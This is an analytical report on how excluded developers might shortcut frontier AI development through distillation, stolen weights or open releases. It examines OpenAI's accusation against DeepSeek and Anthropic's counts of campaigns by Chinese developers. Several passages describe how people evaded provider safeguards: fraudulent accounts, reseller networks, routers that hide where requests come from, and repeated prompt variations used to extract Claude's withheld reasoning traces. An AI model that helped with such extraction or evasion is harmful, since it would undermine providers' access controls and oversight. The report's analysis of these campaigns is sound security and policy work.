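# Distillation, weight theft and open releases as shortcuts to frontier AI for excluded developers

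## What it takes to build a frontier model, and three ways to avoid part of it

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. Most today are large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and commands to other software. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek some months behind. Building one takes a great many specialized chips, an enormous collection of text, people with rare skills, and time.

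A consolidation regime would limit that work to one or a few approved developers. Everyone else would become an excluded developer, meaning one that law, a treaty or a provider's terms of service bar from frontier training, advanced chips or the leading models. No complete regime of this kind exists, but there are detailed proposals for something close to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute). The coalition would also monitor runs above 10²² FLOP, track AI chips and restrict research into better methods. This proposal goes further than consolidation because it would stop frontier development for everyone, but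 consolidation would need the same kinds of restrictions. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes one of them, export controls that would keep high-end hardware from countries outside the agreement. Chinese developers already face a partial version of such a regime, since US export controls limit the chips they can buy and Anthropic's access rules bar them from its models.

Shortcuts matter to such a regime because every outsider that reaches the frontier makes its own attempt at building dangerous systems safely, with its own engineers and its own idea of how much testing is enough. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a halt, argue that anyone who builds superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone. They guess that a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught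 up, and that a US–Chinese pact without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer did. The risk also grows with the number of attempts. If, for illustration, each attempt had an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in five attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real attempts would not be independent, because developers copy each other's methods and therefore each other's mistakes, and nobody knows the true risk of even one attempt. Still, an extra attempt cannot reduce the total risk unless it makes the others safer.

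### The stages of training

A language model consists of code, which specifies a long series of calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in them. Training sets the weights, and the code and weights together are enough to run the model. Few developers document how they turn arbitrary starting weights into a useful model, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the process at length. The team's largest model has about 375 billion weights and competes with other openly published models more than with the best models overall.

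Pretraining comes first and takes most of the compute in the run that produces the model. The developer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps adjusting the weights so that each next token becomes less of a surprise. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the developer looks for weights θ that maximize, on average over the whole collection,

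Σ log P_θ(x_t | x_<t),

where x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is everything before it. The K2 Team did this over 15.1 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reports 33 trillion for the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). What comes out is a base model, which has picked up a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text, but which does not reliably do what a user asks. The K2 Team then ran a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, partly to let the model handle much longer documents.

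Supervised fine-tuning uses nearly the same formula on a narrower dataset. The developer collects prompts x with good answers y and maximizes Σ log P_θ(y_t | x, y_<t), which makes the model more likely to write answers of that kind. The formula is the same whether a paid expert or another company's model wrote y, and most of what people now call distillation relies on this.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task, a checking program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist models this way, in areas such as search and software tool use, with sandboxes and simulated users to practice on. It then merged their weights into one model and used fine-tuning to fill the remaining gaps. Other developers order the stages differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026)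 describes the common pattern as imitation first, to establish the form of an answer, then reinforcement learning, to improve judgment. DeepSeek went through both stages twice when training its reasoning model R1.

Most of the energy used in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the energy that went into Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning version, generating attempts used 87% of the energy specific to its post-training. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each.

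### The experiments behind the final run

A developer's published training cost usually covers only the run that produced the released model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips from the start of training to evaluation, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Morrison and colleagues counted everything for the whole model family and found that it took 8.34 million chip-hours, 82% of which went into trial settings, comparisons and failed runs. Generating training data took another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip. The $2.75 million is therefore a fair estimate of what it costs to train the model once the method is known, but it omits most of the cost of developing that method.

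Commercial developers show the same pattern, as far as outsiders can tell. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared stock-market filings and earlier estimates with the likely cost of released models. They estimated final runs at 9.6% of research compute spending for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, also Chinese. These percentages measure money rather than computation. The MiniMax figure depends on a rough guess about one family of video models, and drops to 12.2% without it.

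The experiments mostly help developers make a long list of small decisions. The K2 Team planned to process about 67 million tokens per training step, but halved that amount after most of its scaled-down tests on tiny models did better with half. Other decisions come up in the middle of a run. Near step 199,555, the model's error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarts from the latest saved copy kept hitting the same spike. The team got past it by rolling back about 3,500 steps, but more spikes appeared a little further on. *K2-Horizon* records 40 such rollbacks in the pretraining of the largest model. Developers who obtain a copy of a finished model don't gain skills like knowing how far to roll back.

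People with such skills are scarce. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also relies on that scarcity, but warns that AI systems are likely to take over part of the research. Chips are even scarcer for anyone under export controls, and much more expensive. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) even claims that talent, data and algorithms are irrelevant where compute is insufficient. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it is writing about and is asking for tighter chip controls, which is a reason to discount the phrasing. But Epoch AI, a research institute, also ranks compute first in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

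### Three routes around part of the work

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the term originally meant training the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet do not reveal those probabilities, so an outsider can only use the finished text as the target output in supervised fine-tuning. Developers also routinely distill their own models, whose probabilities they can see in full. DeepSeek combined its V4 specialists into one model this way. An outsider can use someone else's model to generate training examples, and sometimes to grade the student's own attempts, but still needs a base model to train.

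Weight theft is the copying of a developer's weights without permission. The thief gets the finished model without needing the chips, text and experiments that went into building it. The weights of the largest K2 model take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A thief with the code can run the model, fine-tune it, and see the token probabilities that the owner hides from customers. The weights do not contain the training data in usable form, the code that prepared it, or the record of what failed, so a thief who wants to build the next model has to work out the method separately.

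An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. It gives an excluded developer everything that stolen weights would, without having to steal them, and often comes with a technical report. The K2 Team also published its training data, logs and code, which it says other developers rarely do. However, open-weight models lag behind the frontier. DeepSeek estimates that its V4 is about 3 to 6 months behind the leading closed models on reasoning tests, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that frontier capabilities will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Both estimates depend on some developer near the frontier continuing to release its weights.

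The table sets the routes against the inputs. "No" means that the developer still has to find the input itself.

| Does the route supply it? | Distillation | Stolen weights | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (chips and text) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Example answers | Yes | Yes, the model can write them | Yes, the model can write them |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes, for existing skills | Yes, for existing skills |
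| Method and failed experiments | Hints | No | Sometimes, in part |
| Skilled people | No | No, but running a model takes fewer | No, but running a model takes fewer |
| Chips to run the result | No | No | No |
| Age of the model obtained | Newest one on sale, plus training time | Whatever the thief can reach | Usually months behind |

A developer can combine these three ways. For example, distillation requires a base model to train, which an open release can supply. The developer can then use a closed model as the teacher to add newer skills than the open release has.

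### Why a copy costs less, and what it still costs

Denain and Wu argue that if 80 or 90% of the research compute goes into finding out what works, a developer that already knows can in principle skip much of it. Developers can learn what works without theft or distillation, through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Even knowing that something is possible helps rivals decide where to put their effort. Epoch AI gives the example of Google's AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs. Within seven months, before AlphaFold 2's inner workings were public, a small academic team had a program that scored about 80 on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.

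If the theory is right, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a conclusion from three companies. Both Chinese firms still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so they still have to do research, whatever they learn from the leaders.

A developer that distills also needs its own chips, because it has to make or borrow a base model and then train the student. Reinforcement learning is harder to outsource, because the attempts that train a model must come from that model. Interconnects treats this as the main limit on how much a teacher can help an outsider. Even Anthropic, which considers distillation a serious threat, says that doing it well takes a minimum amount of compute. Estimates of how much distillation saves above that minimum vary considerably.

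Running a finished model is much cheaper than making one. The K2 model's 758 gigabytes fit in the memory of six Nvidia H200 chips, so one standard server with eight can hold it. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would forbid more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, and this server is below that limit. This is partly deliberate, because they want existing models to stay in use, but it would also let someone with a copied model of this size run it unobserved. Serving it to millions of customers, or using thousands of copies for research, would take far more chips, which would be much harder to hide.

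### Catching up, matching and overtaking

Much of the disagreement about shortcuts comes from people having different goals in mind. An excluded developer may want to catch up with an existing model, however long that takes, to match the newest model before a newer one replaces it, or to build a better model than anyone has.

Suppose a leader releases a model in January, and a copier needs five months to collect outputs, train on them and test the result. In June the copy equals the January model. The copier's capability lag, the time since the frontier first reached the copier's current level, is then at least five months. A cheaper copy shortens the lag only if it also arrives sooner. Epoch AI reasons in roughly this way when it compares inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods and training on the leaders' models' outputs. It argues that only the first gives a developer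 with little compute a chance of overtaking the leaders, while the other two mainly help it catch up. It adds that catching up makes it easier to overtake later, since a developer close behind has less ground to make up with an idea of its own.

Lambert offers a partial counterexample showing that a student model can pass its teacher. For a time, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of its larger Claude Opus, and he credits much of that lead to distillation from Opus inside the company. But Anthropic could draw on unreleased versions of Opus and had the compute to iterate quickly. Lambert thinks it unlikely that Chinese developers would pass the US frontier this way, though he doesn't rule it out.

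Which question matters depends on what the regime is for. A government that wants a military or commercial lead cares about the lag, and may tolerate a rival that stays a year behind. If the regime exists to keep everyone below some dangerous level of capability, catching up is a problem even when it happens a year late. And if the regime freezes the frontier, as Scher and colleagues propose, a developer that keeps catching up will eventually match it.

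Even without a shortcut, reaching a given capability gets easier for outsiders over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute required falls about threefold each year. If that trend continues, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take slightly more than 10²⁴ in two years, close to the threshold above which their agreement would ban training. They would restrict research largely for this reason.

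## The 2025 accusation that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when very few developers had released a reasoning model, which writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The best known was OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek also gave away R1's weights and reported very low training costs.

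OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, soon suggested that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. That suggestion combines three claims: that people at DeepSeek collected OpenAI's outputs in bulk, that DeepSeek trained on those outputs, and that R1 owes its reasoning ability to them. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the other two.

### From the first reports to the 2026 memo

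The earliest specific claim came from Microsoft's security researchers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), in the autumn of 2024 they saw people they believed "may be linked to DeepSeek" take a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, the paid interface that lets customers' software send requests to its models. The researchers observed the traffic but only tentatively inferred the link to DeepSeek, and the public learned of it through anonymous sources. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published the volume of data, the account records, the prompts or the name of the model that answered them.

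DeepSeek had ordinary reasons to send requests to OpenAI's models. It used GPT-4 Turbo to judge R1's answers on two standard tests, and it compared R1 with GPT-4o and o1-mini. Such testing would produce some traffic from DeepSeek's staff, though probably not enough to alarm a security team.

David Sacks, the White House's new "AI czar", then said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he released none of it. 404 Media described Sacks, OpenAI and Microsoft as pushing the same explanation for R1's low cost, and mocked OpenAI for complaining after it had taken other people's data without permission. OpenAI's own conduct has no bearing on what DeepSeek did, though the criticism may be fair. Fortune noted early on that OpenAI might struggle to prove distillation.

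On 16 April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee found it "highly likely", as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025), that DeepSeek had used distillation to create an imitation model. Leading US companies told the committee they had "high confidence" of this. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), is less careful and presents the use of unlawfully obtained material as fact.

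The report also included a claim by US industry leaders that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts, according to CyberScoop. An unnamed OpenAI executive wrote to the committee that, according to an internal review, DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs". This is a more serious claim than Microsoft's because it describes people working around a protection. But the executive's next words, which CTech also quotes, are that such outputs "can be used" for distillation. This describes a possible use, so the claim that the outputs were used to train R1 was again an inference. OpenAI did not publish the review or the extracted outputs. It was not a neutral source either, and Gizmodo reported that it had influenced the committee's report.

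The number of accounts, which was in the dozens, is a poor guide to how useful the outputs were. DeepSeek began R1's training with only a few thousand worked examples, and one busy account could collect that many.

OpenAI went further in a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026. According to Taipei Times (2026), it had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 appeared, and it now accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. In the memo, as quoted in a Reuters report carried by The News, OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also said it knew of code that DeepSeek employees had written to obtain outputs from US models automatically "for distillation". DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did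 not immediately respond to Reuters.

The memo is the firmest of these accusations because OpenAI names both the people and the purpose. The think tank FDD treats it as new evidence in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). But OpenAI gives no count, date or sample of the outputs for either of the quoted claims, and one of them concerns US models in general rather than OpenAI's. Much of the memo is also about conduct after R1's release, while DeepSeek was preparing its next model. That conduct doesn't establish how DeepSeek trained R1, though a company that distills in late 2025 may well have done so in 2024. Anthropic did publish numbers that month, for what Just Security describes as more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts used by three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek.

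### DeepSeek's account of its own data

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in a revised version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published after peer review in September 2025. R1 is built on V3-Base, a base model DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek states that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (text generated by a model for use in training). It concedes that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have indirectly picked up knowledge from them. It denies deliberately adding OpenAI-generated text during the cooldown, the last part of pretraining.

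DeepSeek's researchers also told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). They did not publish the training data, so readers cannot check this claim.

These denials are fairly narrow. DeepSeek denies deliberately using synthetic data in pretraining and denies copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. The denials don't cover outputs from other American companies' models, the use of OpenAI's models to grade or rewrite training data, or the roughly 200,000 non-reasoning examples in R1's fine-tuning data, some of which DeepSeek reused from V3. Nothing in DeepSeek's statements shows that it used other companies' models in any of these ways, but the statements could all be true even if OpenAI's outputs helped to train R1.

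DeepSeek's description of one important step also became more specific over time. Before the main training of R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on several thousand worked examples, which it calls cold-start data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which DeepSeek says it explored several ways to obtain them, including "directly prompting models" to write detailed answers, but does not name the models. In the revised paper, DeepSeek says that its own experimental model R1-Zero wrote the examples, that filters kept the correct and readable ones, and that V3 and human annotators cleaned them up. DeepSeek may simply have added the detail that reviewers ask for, but the new account also helps it answer the accusation of copying OpenAI's models, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains the change.

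Stanford CRFM, a research center that scores developers on openness, credited DeepSeek for describing its synthetic data but gave it no credit for disclosing how it acquires data. The center complained, among other things, that DeepSeek had not fully explained what data it acquired between V3 and R1. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay about a published critique of the *Nature* article, makes a similar complaint about opaque disclosure.

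Some accusers have interpreted DeepSeek's papers as an admission. In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood called R1 the product of a distillation attack and cited a paper in which he said DeepSeek described using external data to improve R1. He may have meant the R1 paper, which does describe extra data for R1, but there DeepSeek attributes the reasoning examples to its own models and annotators.

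### R1-Zero and what it can prove

R1-Zero is DeepSeek's best technical evidence. It is a version of V3-Base that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked reasoning examples. The training questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and all had answers that a program could check. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. The program rewarded correct answers and the required layout, and paid no attention to the reasoning in between. The training software then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

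A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16).

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, std is the standard deviation, and A_i is the advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely, and it never has the model imitate a trace that another model wrote. For example, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 point while the others earn 0, ignoring the points for layout, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

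R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers got longer, and it went back over its work more often, with words such as "wait" and "mistake" becoming five to seven times as common. The table compares its scores with those of DeepSeek's other models and those OpenAI had reported for o1.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
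| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests (% preferred) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 | not given |

In mathematics and science, R1-Zero was already about as good as R1. If DeepSeek's description of the training is accurate, R1 didn't need o1's traces to reach o1's level in those subjects. In programming and general requests, much of R1's advantage over R1-Zero came from the later stages, which included fine-tuning on examples. If R1 was trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, they were most likely among those examples.

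Another result in the same paper is less helpful to DeepSeek. Fine-tuning V3-Base on the few thousand cold-start examples produced a model that scored 59.0% on AIME, which is below R1-Zero's score but far above the 15.6% at which R1-Zero started. So a few thousand good traces can transfer a lot of ability. DeepSeek says these traces came from R1-Zero, but a few thousand from o1 might have worked as well, and nobody could tell from the scores alone which it had used.

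R1-Zero also leaves open where V3-Base got its abilities, which matters because a base model has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can make it succeed often. Under the formula above, if all 16 attempts at a question earn the same reward, every attempt equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. A question that the model gets right one time in twenty has about a 56% chance of producing at least one correct attempt in 16 (1 − 0.95¹⁶), but a question that it never gets right teaches it nothing. DeepSeek found that two much smaller models didn't improve meaningfully under this kind of training. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* raises the worry that V3-Base may have guessed well partly because its web data contained other models' answers.

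The dates reduce this worry. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as V3-Base's knowledge cutoff, two months before OpenAI previewed o1. If that is right, the web pages could have contained answers from GPT-4 and other models of that time, but not from o1. Data that left OpenAI's API in the autumn would also have come too late to train V3-Base, though not to fine-tune R1.

DeepSeek ran a control experiment on the same point, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a small open-weight model released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning in a model that never saw o1's output. It doesn't exclude the influence of older OpenAI models, and the score is still far below R1's 79.8%.

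Outsiders can check some of this because DeepSeek published the weights of V3-Base and R1-Zero, so anyone with enough chips can try similar training from the same starting point. Scientific American quotes the view that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way, which would be odd if the method did not work. But the pretraining data is still private, so nobody outside DeepSeek can repeat the experiment from the beginning.

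### What the published costs cover

R1 aroused suspicion partly because of its low cost. DeepSeek's own cost figures come from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the revised R1 paper. Both assume a rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China under earlier export rules.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
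| Training V3 on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The widely quoted figure of $294,000 for R1 covers only the last three stages. It excludes V3-Base, the model R1 was built on, and trial runs with a smaller model on older A100 chips. The V3 figures exclude all earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek also tried and abandoned at least two other training methods for R1. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up 12% of Z.ai's research compute spending. If the runs in the table made up the same share of DeepSeek's, its total research compute spending would be about $49 million. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek has not published the real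 share.

The table also excludes spending on chips, salaries and data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. According to CTech, the House committee alleged that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors, which would be about 29 times as many. DeepSeek could own that many chips and still have spent only what it reported on these runs.

The low total in the table is poor evidence of distillation, which can't explain most of the costs. About 91% of the total went into pretraining V3, on what DeepSeek describes as ordinary web pages and books. Copying o1 would have helped with the later stages, which were already cheap. It might also have saved DeepSeek some experiments and paid annotation, but the published figures leave those out. Just Security takes the later disclosures to show that China's apparent efficiency did not rest on engineering alone, and that may still be true of Chinese AI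 in general.

### The name ChatGPT and similarities of style

DeepSeek's models have sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of copying, because a language model has no special access to its own origins, and the web has accumulated many conversations since late 2022 in which the assistant is ChatGPT. DeepSeek concedes that its web data included many answers from OpenAI's models. Developers usually correct the mistake during fine-tuning, and R1's non-reasoning data included examples about the model's own identity. If there are too few such examples, the model can still identify itself as ChatGPT.

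This evidence is weak, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model deliberately trained on ChatGPT's outputs had an 80% chance of making the mistake, and a model trained only on web text had a 60% chance. Someone who thought deliberate copying was 50% likely should raise that to about 57% after seeing the mistake. The true probabilities might be even closer together, because a developer hiding deliberate copying would search its data for the word "ChatGPT" and delete it.

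Similarity of style is a little more informative, since stylistic habits are harder to remove than a name. OpenAI's statement to the House committee also relied on observations of R1 itself. But OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning traces from users, so the public had no good way to compare them with R1's. Some resemblance would also arise without copying. R1-Zero learned to stop and check its work because doing so led to more correct answers, and o1 may well have learned it for the same reason. R1-Zero also tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, so DeepSeek deliberately changed the style by having annotators rewrite examples in a conversational first person, and R1 learned to write "I". DeepSeek warns that the lively tone of R1's traces mostly reflects these choices, so the tone is weak evidence of where the reasoning ability came from.

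A better test would look for rare errors or odd phrasings that appear in the output of OpenAI's models but not on the public web, then check whether R1 repeats them far more often than unrelated models do. OpenAI is well placed to run such a test because it has the full traces, but it has not published one.

### What the record supports

People connected with DeepSeek probably collected outputs from OpenAI's models in ways that OpenAI had tried to prevent. OpenAI has made this claim in increasing detail, and DeepSeek's published denials cover what it trained on but not whether it accessed the models this way. But the evidence comes from OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek, and from OpenAI's largest backer, and no independent party has published an examination of the logs.

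Whether DeepSeek trained R1 on those outputs is still unresolved. It had the opportunity, and a few thousand examples would have been enough to make a difference. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to release the extracted outputs and DeepSeek its fine-tuning data, and neither seems likely to. The further claim that R1's reasoning is essentially a copy of o1's is hard to reconcile with R1-Zero, unless DeepSeek misdescribed that experiment.

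Even if the accusation is true, DeepSeek needed about 2.7 million chip-hours to make a base model. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, with 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens. That is more than three times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. Enforcing that limit would have stopped V3, and therefore R1, which was built on it. If DeepSeek had only lost access to OpenAI's API, it would still have had V3-Base and a method that, by its own figures, was enough to match o1 in mathematics.

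## What access logs, government advisories and Chinese documents show

When OpenAI accused DeepSeek, it did not publish how much data it thought DeepSeek had taken. In 2026 Anthropic published counts for several Chinese developers, and three US security agencies then named six companies in a joint advisory. Reuters read what Chinese researchers, companies and officials had written about their own work. Together, these sources make it very likely that Chinese developers have collected outputs from US models on a large scale. It is much harder to establish how much those outputs improved the developers' models.

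### Anthropic's first counts

Anthropic published the first of these counts on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is presumably one request and Claude's response. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so these developers could not have signed up as ordinary customers.

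MiniMax had most of the total, over 13 million exchanges, mainly about programming and using software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on similar subjects plus data analysis, images and computer-use agents (models that can operate a computer to carry out a task over many steps). DeepSeek had just over 150,000. Some of its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, and others had it grade answers against a list of criteria, which is useful for scoring attempts in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those topics.

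The accounts were in false names, so Anthropic tried to identify who was behind them by comparing internet addresses and metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. In some cases, other companies had noticed the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic says it is highly confident in all three attributions. This is the right sort of evidence, but Anthropic published its conclusions without the records, so outsiders cannot check the matches.

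The developers mostly bought access from resellers, who run large networks of accounts and replace the ones that Anthropic bans, within hours according to Just Security. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. To separate the two, Anthropic looks for repetition, such as variations on one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A company that uses Claude to process a large archive would also send similar prompts many times, but would have less reason to spread them over hundreds of false identities.

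DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges make up only about 1% of the total. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would come to 1.5 billion tokens, or one for every 22,000 that DeepSeek used to pretrain the larger V4 model. But a few thousand good reasoning examples made a large difference to V3-Base, and a grade takes only a few tokens to write. Claude could therefore have improved particular skills in DeepSeek's models, but the small count makes it unlikely that Claude supplied most of what they can do.

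The MiniMax case is unusual because Anthropic noticed the traffic before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic then released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to it. This suggests that a developer with accounts in place can start learning from a new teacher model almost immediately. Its capability lag then comes from the time it needs to collect enough outputs and train on them, and from whatever the student model fails to learn. The switch is not strong evidence of distillation, since ordinary customers also like to try a new model at once.

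### Alibaba and the later counts

In June 2026 Anthropic made a larger accusation, this time against Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. The accusation came in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren ahead of a hearing on AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts the alleged total at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, from roughly 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

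On 10 September Anthropic published a broader report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributing campaigns since February to seven developers based in China. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (which trades as Z.ai outside China), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The table gives the counts for five of them, using the periods that EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports for Zhipu and Xiaomi. The daily averages are the counts divided by the number of days in each period.

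| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | over 151 million | 1,640,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
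| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are not comparable because Anthropic counted over such different periods. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they cannot be added. The exchanges described in the letter account for at most 28.8 million of the 151 million, leaving at least 122 million. If all of those came after 5 June, they averaged about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either Alibaba's traffic rose steeply in June, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba and the letter's figure was too low.

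DeepSeek's July count is about 80 times its February one and covers only two weeks. If Anthropic's attribution is correct, a small count is no longer a reason to dismiss the accusation. The July traffic came too late to have helped train R1.

The number of accounts features in most of the headlines but is not very informative, because use per account varies between campaigns. The February campaigns averaged around 670 exchanges per account. Zhipu, according to Infobae, used 273 accounts for 770,609 exchanges in ten days, or about 2,800 each.

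Several of these campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning traces, which Anthropic summarizes or withholds to make copying harder. Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all found ways to obtain them. One developer, which Anthropic does not name, sent over 12,000 test requests with different wordings. Most failed, and the developer then used the successful wordings in a larger campaign.

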